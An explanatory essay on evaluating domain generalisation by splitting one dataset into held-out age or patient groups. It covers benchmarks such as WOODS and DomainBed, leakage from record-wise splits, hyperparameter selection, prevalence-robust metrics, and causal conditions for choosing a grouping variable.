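# Testing domain generalisation by splitting one dataset by age or patient group

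## Domains, held-out groups and the measures used

Domain generalisation is the task of training a prediction model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source it was not trained on. Researchers with only one dataset often study it by dividing the people in that dataset into groups, training on some groups and testing on another.

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a collection of ten benchmarks for time-series data, includes a test of a sleep-stage classifier across age groups. Researchers train the classifier on adults under 80 and test it on people over 80. It takes thirty seconds of signals from a sleeper, mainly the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and assigns them to one of six stages: awake, REM sleep, or one of four depths of non-REM sleep. The data cover 100 people over two nights each: 32 aged 20 to 40,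 29 aged 40 to 60, 23 aged 60 to 80 and 16 aged 80 to 100.

A random split of the same data instead estimates in-distribution accuracy, which is how well the model does on new people from the same mix of ages. If the researchers set aside a random fifth of the participants, about three of the twenty test participants will be over 80, and the model will have learned from the other thirteen people in that age group. A larger random test set makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. Shuffling the thirty-second segments instead of the people makes the test weaker, because segments from one person's night then appear in both the training and test sets. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, regard random splits as limited evidence of robustness for this reason, and cite earlier studies in which performance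 fell by up to about 40% on unseen users or datasets.

### One variable, three kinds of test

A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and outcomes Y. It can be a hospital, a recording machine, a calendar year or a group of patients. *MEASURE* (2025), a paper on sleep staging, lists age, gender and disease among the factors that make EEG signals differ from person to person, and uses these factors to define its domains.

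Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat both the training data and the test data as mixtures of domains, each domain with a weight. In domain generalisation, the test domains have a training weight of zero. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training and only the weights change. Domain adaptation is a separate setting in which some data from the test domain are available during training, often inputs without outcomes. Age bands can serve for all of them:

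| Setting | What the model learns from | What the researchers test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Recordings of people under 80, with sleep stages marked | People over 80 |
| Domain adaptation | The same, plus recordings of people over 80 with no stages marked | People over 80 |
| Subpopulation shift | Marked recordings from all four age bands | A population with many more over-80s, or whichever band has the lowest accuracy |

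Only the test in the top row supports a claim about people whom the training data leave out altogether. In practice, the types of test can overlap. Including two people over 80 in the training set would make the test what Koh and colleagues call a hybrid. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) similarly criticise an earlier study of pneumonia detection in two hospitals. They would class it as subpopulation shift because its training and test domains overlapped so much.

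Here the over-80s are the held-out group. A study can use a single fixed split like this, called a one-way split, or it can repeat the test until every age band has been held out once, which is called leave-one-group-out.

### What can change between groups

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). For example, older patients have high blood-pressure readings more often, even where a given reading carries the same risk at any age. Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y). In the *WOODS* sleep data, people aged 20 to 40 are awake in 16% of the segments and people over 80 in 48%, while the share of the deepest sleep stage falls from 6.6% to 0.4%. Concept shift is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, P(Y|X). For example, a blood creatinine level that is normal for a muscular 30-year-old can indicate impaired kidneys in a frail 85-year-old.

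These changes seldom occur alone, and label shift can cause concept shift. Suppose that a certain ambiguous waveform is twice as likely during waking as during sleep, at every age. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person showing it is awake are twice the ratio of waking to sleeping segments in their age group. Among the under-80s, who are awake in 25% of segments, the probability of waking is then 39%, so the better answer is "asleep". Among the over-80s it is 65%, so the better answer is "awake". A model that has learned the odds for younger people perfectly will therefore be wrong on most such segments from older people, even though the waveform is twice as likely during waking in both groups.

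A spurious correlation is a link between input and outcome that helps prediction in some domains but fails or reverses in others. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues built an artificial example from simple waves, each with a high-frequency and a low-frequency component. The high-frequency component matches the correct label 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency component matches it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on the low-frequency component because it predicts the label better in the training data. Its accuracy in the test domain is then about 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

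### Measuring the drop

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the held-out group. It is hard to interpret alone, because a group such as the over-80s may be harder to classify whatever data the model was trained on. Researchers therefore report a shift gap, which is the difference between out-of-distribution accuracy and a reference accuracy. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the reference used.

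With the artificial waves, a model trained on the two training domains reaches 85% on new cases from those domains, which suggests a gap of 75 points between that figure and its accuracy on the test domain. A model that relied only on the high frequency, the signal that holds in every domain, could not close that gap, because the high frequency is right only 75% of the time. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues prefer to train a reference model on all the domains, including the test domain, and measure its accuracy on the test domain. Across all three domains, the low frequency agrees with the label only 60% of the time on average, so the reference model relies on the high frequency and reaches 75%. This reduces the gap to 65 points, all of which a better method might recover. For the over-80s in the sleep data, the same calculation gives a gap of about five points, some of which may be due only to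 the reference model's larger training set.

For yes-or-no outcomes, medical studies often report the AUC instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### The worst-case aim

The formal aim of domain generalisation is to find a predictor whose error is tolerable even in the least favourable domain. Write R(f, d) for the average loss, or risk, of predictor f in domain d, and E for the set of all domains on which the predictor might have to work, seen and unseen. The problem is then:

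min over f of [ max over d in E of R(f, d) ]

The problem has no useful solution unless E is restricted. For any rule that assigns the six sleep stages, there is a conceivable domain in which the true stage of each segment is always the one the rule is least likely to output, so the rule's error there is at least five-sixths. Picking a stage at random has an error of exactly five-sixths in every domain. If E contains every conceivable domain, no rule can therefore have a lower worst-case error than random guessing, as Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also point out.

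Every method needs an assumption about what the unseen domains share with the training domains. A common one is that some features of the input keep the same relation to the outcome in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call such assumptions untestable, which is true at training time because there are no data from the unseen domain. Nobody can compute the maximum risk over unobserved domains either. Zhang and colleagues state the worst-case aim but, like most of the field, measure the risk in one unseen domain at a time.

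In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) pursue a less demanding aim. They treat the domains as random draws from a population of domains and minimise the expected error on a new domain. This average error can be low even when the error for one age band is high.

### Training methods

The experiments in the literature mostly compare a handful of training methods. Apart from the baseline, each adds a penalty or a set of weights to ordinary training:

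- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the baseline. It pools the training groups and minimises the average error, with no regard to which group a case came from.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on top of which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. The usual implementation adds a penalty that grows when rescaling the classifier's output would lower the error in any one domain.
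- Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises the variance of the risk across training domains, and so favours models that do about equally well in each.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) keeps raising the weight of the domains with the largest current error.
- Spectral decoupling penalises the squared size of the model's raw output scores. The purpose is to stop one strong feature from crowding out the others.
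- IB-ERM, where the letters stand for "information bottleneck", penalises the variance of the model's internal features within each domain, which squeezes out detail that the prediction does not need.
- Domain-adversarial training, also known as DANN, adds a second network that learns to identify the domain from the internal features. The main network learns features that make this identification fail.

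Domain-adversarial training has a particular problem with age. If the features had the same distribution in both groups, the model would predict waking equally often at 30 and at 85. The true shares of waking differ by 32 percentage points, so the error rates in the two groups would add up to at least 32 points. A variant of the method avoids this by matching the features separately within each outcome class.

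### Does any of them beat ordinary training?

The reference point is DomainBed, the test platform that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built in 2020. They compared ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. Every method used the same network and data augmentation, and was tried with twenty random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose the settings using data from the training domains only, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. No method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any of their three ways of choosing settings.

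How the settings are chosen can affect results on held-out groups. That study included Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a deliberately misleading colour added. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when the researchers chose the settings using test-domain data, which a real user would not have. When they used the training domains instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

The finding has largely held through 2025 and 2026 for training objectives, but some other changes to training have improved results. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) raised ERM's average on five of the DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 68.9% by training longer, starting from better weights and averaging the weights over the course of training. The best earlier method had reached 68.1%. Napoli and Borin ran more than 410,000 experiments on movement data from phones and found no alternative objective that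 was significantly better than ERM overall. Combining tuned ERM with a modified network architecture gained 2.9 points when the held-out domain was another dataset. With pretraining added, the gain was up to 4.9 points when the held-out domain was another position on the body.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, call the gains of specialised methods over ERM marginal in models that combine video, sound and other signals. This slightly understates their results, since the best method was about five points ahead of ERM on kitchen videos and eight on motor faults. But the best method changed with the task. MBCD led on most of the kitchen comparisons but came last on the motor data, below ERM, so the results offer little help in choosing a method for a new problem.

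Papers that propose new medical methods tend to report better results for the older ones. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and VREx improve significantly on ERM for retinal images. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) predicts readmission across institutions and reports an AUC of 0.58 for IRM and 0.51 for the plain baseline. A baseline that close to chance is easy to beat, whereas the DomainBed result concerned a well-tuned baseline.

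Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation of why ERM is so hard to beat on images. A dog has the same label in a photograph and in a sketch, so a single classifier suits every domain, and pooling the data is enough to find it. Under concept shift, they prove that pooling is suboptimal and that a model which also receives information about the domain can do better. In the ambiguous waveform example, "awake" is right 65% of the time for people over 80 and "asleep" 35%, so a model that ignores age and predicts "asleep" is 30 points less accurate on those segments than one that predicts "awake". Patient groups may well resemble this case more than photographs and sketches, so the DomainBed result needs checking before it is applied to them.

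### Why split a single dataset

Testing directly whether a model works at other hospitals requires data from those hospitals, with outcomes that experts have labelled in the same way. Zhang and colleagues note that such data are not always feasible to get. Many large clinical models were trained on data from one site. The widely used intensive-care dataset MIMIC-III, for instance, comes from a single medical centre in Boston.

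Data from several sources also differ in ways unrelated to the patients. Hospitals use different equipment and code the same diagnosis differently. Napoli and Borin used phone datasets that had already gone through a common pipeline to align sampling rates, units and the treatment of gravity. Another sleep dataset in *WOODS* came from 15 machines with different channels and sampling rates. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues kept only the five machines with the most data so that all would share a reasonable number of channels, 19. The people recorded on these machines still differed in age, with an average of 73 on one machine and between 26 and 37 on the other four. A drop in accuracy on the machine with older sleepers could therefore come from the equipment or from their age.

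Splitting one dataset by age is meant to vary the patients while keeping the measurement fixed. How well this works depends on the dataset. The age-band sleep data come from two machines that recorded separate sets of people, so Gagnon-Audet and colleagues had to resample the signals and keep only the four channels the machines shared.

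## Building the split, step by step

### Choosing the variable and the cut

The test data should differ from the training data in the same way that the model's future patients will. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) set out this rule in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. If a hospital plans to use a model on patients older than any in its training data, age is the natural variable to split on. If it plans to accept a new kind of referral, the route of admission is a better choice.

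Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use a range of such variables in a suite of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They divide hospital readmissions by admission source, hypertension by body-mass category and childhood lead exposure by poverty level. They kept only datasets in which well-tuned ordinary models showed a statistically significant gap. This suits a benchmark meant to be hard, but it means the suite cannot be used to estimate how often such a split produces no drop. Selection is also a problem, on a smaller scale, for a researcher with one dataset. Trying ten variables and reporting the one with the largest drop will exaggerate the model's fragility, so the researcher should choose the variable before seeing the results.

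Variables such as admission source already come in categories, but age has to be divided into groups. Bands of equal width are easy to explain but can leave uneven groups, such as the 32 people aged 20 to 40 and the 16 over 80 in the sleep data. Quantiles give control over group size. In *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models*, Jiang, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2022) cut one column of a table at its 25% or 75% quantile, train on the larger side and test on the remaining quarter. In the sleep data, a cut at the upper quartile would put 25 people in the test group: the 16 over 80 and the nine oldest from the band below. The quantile has to be calculated over people rather than thirty-second segments, because older sleepers contribute more segments each, and the oldest quarter of segments comes from only about 19 people.

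Any single cut is a little arbitrary, since it assigns a 79-year-old and an 81-year-old to different domains. Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating the test over as many variables and quantiles as the data and computing power allow. They use the splits to compare hypotheses about causal structure, building a network that predicts each variable only from its supposed causes and preferring the hypothesis with the lower error on most of the deliberate splits. On simulated pendulum data, an ordinary neural network's error rose from 0.02 on a random split to 10.27 on a deliberate one. With the correct causal structure built in, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.26.

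Their medical example, which uses patients with head injuries from ground-level falls, is weaker. One of the splits is by diastolic blood pressure. A model with a causal arrow from age to other illnesses had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.035 without the arrow. But its training error was also lower, and in both models the test error was slightly less than 1.5 times the training error. The arrow therefore improved the fit but had no visible effect on how well the fit generalised.

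Repeating the split with different variables and quantiles is useful because it shows whether a result depends on one threshold. Three continuous variables, each cut at two quantiles, give six splits. All six use the same patients, so they provide much less evidence than six separate datasets would.

### One-way, leave-one-group-out or pairwise

A one-way split suits cases where the direction of use is known, such as from younger patients to older ones. But if all the training patients form one group, IRM, VREx and GroupDRO can't be used, because they compare training domains with each other and need at least two. Five of the fifteen TableShift tasks have only one training domain, so Gardner and colleagues could not run those methods on them. Dividing the under-80s into three age bands avoids the problem.

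Leave-one-group-out gives a result for every group but requires training many networks. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried 20 random hyperparameter settings three times for each held-out group, which comes to 240 networks for one training method on four age bands. The held-out groups also test somewhat different abilities. A model tested on people aged 40 to 60 has trained on data from both younger and older people and can interpolate, but a model tested on the over-80s has to extrapolate. An average over the bands hides this difference, so the results should be reported separately for each band.

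Pairwise testing means training a model on each group in turn and testing it on each of the others. Four groups give twelve results, which can show that moving from young to old is harder than moving from old to young. The results can also mislead, because a model trained on 32 young adults has twice as many people to learn from as one trained on 16 over-80s. Drawing the same number of people from each group removes that difference.

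Under any of these designs, the researchers must also decide whether to keep age as an input, and apply the same decision to every model they compare.

### Keeping people apart

In a record-wise split, researchers assign records to sets at random, regardless of whom they belong to, as when they shuffle the sleep segments instead of the sleepers. A subject-wise split keeps all of a person's records in the same set.

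Saeb and colleagues explain the danger with four imaginary people and a test for Parkinson's disease that uses walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person has ten records, the model will be 100% accurate in a record-wise test, because the training data already include a healthy person who walks at exactly 0.4. On new people its accuracy is about 50%, because it has learned to recognise individuals, which is much easier than recognising the disease.

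They then measured the effect on phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six everyday activities. With record-wise splitting, the error was about 2%, however many people the data included. With subject-wise splitting, the error was 27% with two people and levelled off at about 7% with all 30. They also reviewed the literature and found that almost half of the studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors used record-wise splitting.

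The inflation can be much larger for diagnosis. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, trained more than 100,000 networks on EEG data. Under record-wise splitting, three of their four network designs scored close to 100% at detecting Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. Under subject-wise splitting, the best design had a median of 85.4% for Parkinson's and 58.1% for a three-way choice between Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia and good health. The drop was smaller for identifying which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. Everybody in that dataset supplied examples of every class, so recognising the person did not reveal the class. Sleep staging is like the fist task in this respect, but the activity data show that scores on such tasks can still drop by several points.

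Holding out an age group means testing the model on people who weren't in the training data, so the reference accuracy has to come from new people too. Suppose a team working with activity data like Saeb's holds out the oldest participants and finds an error of 12% on them. That is ten points above the record-wise error of 2%, but only five above the subject-wise error of 7%. The other five points of the ten-point gap come from testing on new people, and would have appeared even if the held-out people had been the same age as everyone else.

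*Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, a tutorial on health-care data, points out that health records contain repeated measurements at irregular times. A patient admitted at 79 and again at 81 would have records on both sides of a split at age 80. The simplest remedy is to assign each patient to a group by their age at the first record and keep all their records in that group.

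### Three reference points

Even with people kept apart, researchers can subtract the held-out accuracy from three different references. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues list all three. For a split at age 80 they are:

| Reference model learns from | Researchers score it on | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| People under 80 | New people under 80 | The change in accuracy a user would notice on moving to older patients |
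| People of all ages | New people over 80 | What the model lost because its training data left out the over-80s |
| People over 80 only | New people over 80 | The distance from a specialist model for that group |

The first takes the least compute because both numbers come from one model. TableShift uses it throughout. Its weakness is that the two numbers come from different patients, and the older patients may simply be harder to classify.

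The second reference compares two models on the same patients, which removes that difficulty. It requires some over-80s for training and others for testing. With 16 of them, the researchers could include eight in the reference model's training set and test on the other eight, then swap the halves. Each time, they can remove eight younger people from that training set so that both models learn from 84 people.

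The third has a worse problem with sample size. Training on the target group alone would leave perhaps twelve over-80s for training and four for testing. A network trained on twelve over-80s may well do worse on the test set than one trained on 84 younger people. The gap would then be negative, as though the shift had helped. Cutting the younger training set to twelve people makes the comparison fair, but the result is then for a model trained on so little data that nobody would use it.

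*BREEDS* (2020), an image benchmark that holds out subclasses of familiar categories, uses this third reference. Accuracy fell by more than 30% for most of its models when they were tested on the new subclasses. Retraining the final layer on target images recovered part of the loss, but the models stayed less accurate than those trained on target images from the start. Harder images alone therefore do not explain the drop. Few patient datasets are large enough to repeat that comparison.

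Even when the target group is large, a model trained only on that group can set a reference that other methods can't reach. With the artificial waves from *WOODS*, a model trained on the test domain alone can learn to predict the opposite of what the low frequency suggests and be right 90% of the time. The gap to this reference is 80 points, more than with either of the other references. No method could close it without data from the test domain, because nothing in the training domains shows that the relationship reverses. For patient groups, it is usually better to report the first two references together, because one describes the gap users will notice and the other how much of that gap more inclusive training data might close.

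### Choosing settings without seeing the held-out group

Every training method has hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, and somebody has to choose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for doing so is incomplete. They describe three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training group, pools these parts and picks the settings with the best accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the unseen group resembles the training groups.
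- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each *training* group in turn, picks the settings with the best average on those groups, and then retrains on all of them. It assumes that the groups are draws from a common population of groups.
- Oracle selection picks the settings that do best on data from the test group.

The second rule assumes that the bands are a random draw from a population of bands. This is doubtful for age, because ages have an order and the over-80s are at the end of it. The rule also trains each trial model on only two of the three remaining bands. Training-domain validation is the usual choice, and Gardner and colleagues used it to tune every TableShift model over 100 trials.

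The people in the validation set must differ from those who supply the reference score. Del Pup and colleagues tested what happens when the same person's data is used both to decide when to stop training and to calculate the final score. DeepConvNet, a fairly large network, then looked best on the two disease tasks, with a median accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's. When they used separate people for each purpose, the smallest of the four networks did best. The choice of validation people matters a lot in small datasets. For the largest network, it could change accuracy on the same Parkinson's test group by more than 40 points.

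Oracle scores are optimistic for two reasons. First, the best measured score is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will then score about 73.7% on average. Retesting the chosen setting on other people from the held-out group removes this excess. Second, the setting was chosen to suit the held-out group. This advantage remains after retesting, but a real user would not have it, because they would have no data from that group when choosing a setting.

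Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit the damage by checking the test group only once per setting and fixing the length of training in advance. They note that these limits can also make oracle scores too low. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues instead use the training groups to decide when to stop training, and the test group to choose among the finished models. For ordinary training with ages 20 to 40 held out, this raised accuracy from 65.9% to 69.9% and cut the gap from 8.2 to 4.2 points, so the selection rule mattered about as much as the shift that remained. In each of the other three age bands, it added less than half a point.

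Information about the test group can also leak without an explicit oracle, for instance when a researcher narrows the range of settings after seeing earlier results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, suggest testing each trained model on several held-out domains at once, so that its settings can't be chosen to suit just one of them. On three domains of a photograph dataset, oracle selection added 0.49 points when each domain had its own settings and 0.10 when one model was used for all three. On three other domains, the advantage fell proportionally less, from 1.26 to 0.72. Doing the same with the sleep data might mean holding out everyone over 60, 39 of the 100 participants.

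### What pretraining may already have shown the model

Yu and colleagues also question whether the held-out domain is unseen. Most image models in this field start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When photographs are the held-out domain, the model has in effect already been trained on them and their labels.

The evidence comes from comparing two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Retraining only the last layer relies on what the network learned in pretraining, while retraining the whole network relies more on the training domains. On a dataset of household objects, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen domains, against 65.5% for retraining everything. The advantage tended to be larger for domains that looked more like ImageNet. On sketches, which look very unlike ImageNet images, retraining everything gave 77.1%, against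 45.9% for retraining only the last layer. The last-layer method's advantage disappeared with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels.

This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because retraining a whole network on a small dataset can also damage generally useful features, which would produce a similar pattern without any leak. The concern still applies to medicine. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) now discusses pretrained foundation models alongside older methods. If the pretraining recordings included people over 80, a later split at 80 tests only whether the model works on over-80s when they are left out of its *final* training stage. Yu and colleagues recommend self-supervised pretraining or none. For patient data, a researcher should also find out which ages the pretraining data covered.

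### Choosing measures that survive a change in prevalence

Accuracy can change between groups even when the model works equally well in both. Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7: it detects 90% of the people who have a disease and clears 70% of those who do not. Both figures are the same at every age, but 20% of the young have the disease and 50% of the old do. Its accuracy is then:

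- young: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74
- old: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80

A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model works better on older patients. If sensitivity and specificity were swapped, accuracy would instead fall from 86% in younger patients to 80% in older patients. When only prevalence differs between the groups, the accuracy gap is the difference in prevalence times the difference between sensitivity and specificity, here 0.3 × 0.2, or six points. Accuracy is also a poor way to rank models within the younger group, where a rule that labels everyone healthy scores 80% and the classifier scores 74%.

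In the TableShift tasks, the size of the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in how common each outcome was. This does not prove that prevalence caused the gaps, but it is a good reason to check prevalence before considering more complicated explanations.

The simplest check is recall for each class, the share of that class that the model identifies correctly. In a yes-or-no task, the two recalls are sensitivity and specificity, and in this example each is the same in both groups. Their mean is balanced accuracy, the measure Del Pup and colleagues report, and here it is 80% in both groups. The AUC also stays the same as long as sick people's scores have the same distribution in both groups and healthy people's scores do too. This can fail if, for example, healthy 85-year-olds look more like patients than healthy 30-year-olds do.

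None of these measures shows whether the model's probabilities are right. Of the young people the classifier flags, 43% have the disease (0.18 out of 0.42), compared with 75% of the old people it flags (0.45 out of 0.60). A model that learned from the young to assign a 43% risk to a positive result would badly understate the risk for the old, even with the same AUC in both groups. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, therefore needs a separate check in the held-out group, especially when doctors act on the predicted risk itself.

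### A short protocol

1. Write down the intended use, and choose the variable, the cut points and the direction of the test before training anything.
2. Assign each person to one group for good, and count people when setting quantiles.
3. Decide whether the grouping variable stays among the inputs, and check which groups any pretraining data covered.
4. Lock away the held-out group. Divide the people in the training groups into three sets: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the reference score.
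5. Choose settings and stopping points by training-domain validation. If an oracle score is useful as a diagnostic, label it as one and keep it out of comparisons with ordinary scores.
6. Score the final model once on the held-out group and once on the new people from the training groups.
7. If the held-out group is large enough to divide, train a second model on all groups with the same number of people, and compare the two models on the same held-out patients.
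8. Report prevalence, recall for each class, AUC and calibration for every group, next to accuracy.
9. Repeat with other cut points and, where the intended use allows it, other variables, and report all the results.

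## Theory: what the grouping variable must satisfy

Researchers can split a dataset on any column, but the meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on the column. The conditions for a good splitting variable come from causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, looked for the causes of an outcome by comparing data from several environments, their word for domains. IRM and related methods later used the same idea.

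### The invariance assumption

They assume that some set of inputs S gives the same P(Y | S) in every environment. The distribution of the inputs can change in any way. In the linear version, the outcome follows the same equation everywhere:

Y = μ + γ·X + ε

Here γ is zero for inputs outside S, and the noise ε is independent of the inputs in S and has the same distribution in each environment. The nonlinear version compares the distribution of Y given S = s between environments, but only at values of s that occur in both.

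The direct causes of the outcome form such a set, provided nothing else affecting the outcome changes between environments. Suppose blood pressure and smoking were the only direct causes of stroke. A hospital with more smokers would see more strokes, but a smoker with a given blood pressure would have the same risk at any hospital. If the set left out smoking, patients with the same blood pressure would have a higher risk at the hospital with more smokers. Including a consequence of stroke can also make the estimated risk for patients with the same recorded features differ between hospitals. For example, weakness in one arm is a good sign of stroke, but its reliability depends on how carefully each hospital records it.

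To find the causes, Peters and colleagues test every subset of the inputs and report only the inputs that appear in every passing subset. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true set S passes with probability at least 95%, and whenever it passes, every reported input belongs to it. But the method often reports no inputs. With a single environment, even the empty set passes, so no input belongs to every passing subset.

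They tried the method on yeast, with 160 normal samples as one environment and 1,479 samples that each lacked one gene as the other. The method found eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against held-out deletion experiments, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and no rival method got more than two out of eight. Eight pairs is a small sample, but few studies of this kind allow any such check. When looking for the causes of a gene's activity, they left out the sample that lacked that gene, because the deletion had changed the outcome directly.

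### Splitting data without an experiment

Patient datasets seldom contain deliberate interventions. Peters and colleagues therefore discuss whether researchers can create environments by dividing purely observational data on some variable U. They require that U is neither the outcome nor a descendant of it, where a descendant is anything the outcome affects, directly or through other variables. A variable that takes its value before the outcome occurs meets this requirement. For the direct causes S and any grouping h(U), it then follows that

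P(Y | S, h(U) = z) = P(Y | S) for every group z.

This is because a non-descendant carries no further information about the outcome once we know all the direct causes. U may itself be one of the causes, although they expect the method to detect more when it is not. If hidden variables affect both the inputs and the outcome, the split must not depend on those either. Meeting these conditions keeps false discoveries rare, but they leave open how many of the true causes such a split can reveal.

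Their example uses 13 attributes of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools, including sex, race, test scores, family income and whether the parents were college graduates. The outcome is whether the pupil earned a bachelor's degree or higher. They split the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles, assuming that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree. Distance also comes before the degree in time.

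Of 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because the share of pupils with degrees differed too much between the two groups. Only two attributes had a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. A higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Peters and colleagues call the effect of test scores plausible but offer the analysis only as an illustration, because the true causes are hard to verify.

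The example also shows how strict the conditions are. Parents who value education may choose to live near a college and also push their children towards a degree. If the 13 attributes do not capture this, the split depends on a hidden cause of the outcome, even though distance comes first in time. A strong enough hidden cause would make every set fail, so the 1,565 passes are some evidence against one that strong. But the test only checks whether the average prediction error is the same in both groups, and it can miss a moderate violation.

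In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) still start from much the same assumptions. They state separately that the environment must not directly affect the outcome. This is stricter than requiring that the outcome not affect the environment, and many patient variables meet one requirement but not the other.

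### Which patient variables qualify

| Grouping variable | Does the outcome affect it? | Does it affect the outcome in ways the other inputs miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first record | No | Often |
| Sex | No | Sometimes, for example through hormones nobody measured |
| Arm of a randomised trial | No | Yes, if the treatments differ in effect |
| Risk category calculated from the inputs at admission | No | No, unless doctors treat the categories differently |
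| Total length of stay | Usually | Possibly, for example through infections caught in hospital |

These answers can depend on exactly how the variable is defined. Illness cannot change a person's date of birth, and Paul and colleagues argue that age causes molecular changes in the body, not the reverse. But an aggressive form of a disease may cause symptoms sooner, so a split on age at diagnosis is partly a split on the disease itself.

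A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance. Outside a trial, doctors often choose the treatment according to how ill the patient looks, and the dataset omits much of what they notice. A split by treatment then depends on a hidden cause of the outcome. If doctors switch patients to another drug after a relapse, the outcome also affects which treatment group a patient is in.

*Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) warns that survival can differ between groups that had different treatments, even when their initial measurements match. It advises caution about sorting such patients into high and low risk to predict the effect of a third treatment. It can still be valid to ask whether a biomarker predicts survival regardless of treatment.

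Splitting patients by a risk category that is purely a function of the inputs leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. But low-risk and high-risk patients then have no combination of inputs in common, so a model trained on one group has to extrapolate to the other, and researchers can't confirm that the relationship holds by comparing patients with the same inputs. If the category also depends on a later test result that reveals the disease, P(Y | X) differs between the groups.

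### Splitting on a consequence of the outcome

Length of stay is a tempting variable because almost every hospital records it. Take 1,000 imaginary patients, of whom half are frail. One in five has a complication, and frailty makes no difference to this risk. Suppose that 80% of patients who are frail, have a complication or both stay longer than a week, compared with 20% of everybody else. The share of patients with a complication is then:

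| | Short stay | Long stay | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Not frail | 6% | 50% | 20% |

Frailty appears to more than triple the risk among short stays and to cut it by more than half among long stays. Robust patients who stay for more than a week often do so because of a complication. A model trained on short stays would learn that frailty raises risk and would then rank long-stay patients in the wrong order. The researchers would record a spurious correlation that reverses between groups, when dividing the patients by length of stay had created it.

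A variable with two causes is a collider, and conditioning on it or on any of its descendants makes those causes dependent (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025, *When Shift Happens*). Here length of stay is the collider, caused by frailty and complications. If length of stay depended on complications alone, the damage would be milder because the groups would differ only in how common complications are. The AUC would be unaffected, but the predicted risks would be wrong.

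A hospital may still want a model for patients who have already stayed a week. Researchers can define the group as everyone still in hospital on day seven and predict only complications that begin later. A later complication cannot affect who was there on day seven, and the model can use earlier ones as inputs.

Selection can also happen before the data reach the researcher. If a hospital admits young people only when they are seriously ill but admits old people more readily, the young and old patients in its records will differ in ways that young and old people in general do not. Age passes the test, but the split still reflects the admission policy. This may be acceptable if the model is for use in the same hospital, but may be misleading if it is meant for general practice.

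### The dilemma of age

Age usually meets the requirement that length of stay fails, but it often affects the outcome directly. If researchers then leave age out of the inputs, P(Y | X) differs between age groups. If they include it, the model must extrapolate to held-out ages outside the range of the training data.

Suppose the outcome is X + 0.1 × age, where X is a measurement independent of age, and the training data contain equal numbers of people aged 30 and 50. The outcome is X + 3 at age 30 and X + 5 at age 50. Without age as an input, the best prediction is X + 4, which is off by 1 in each group. At age 80 the outcome is X + 8, so the prediction is too low by 4.

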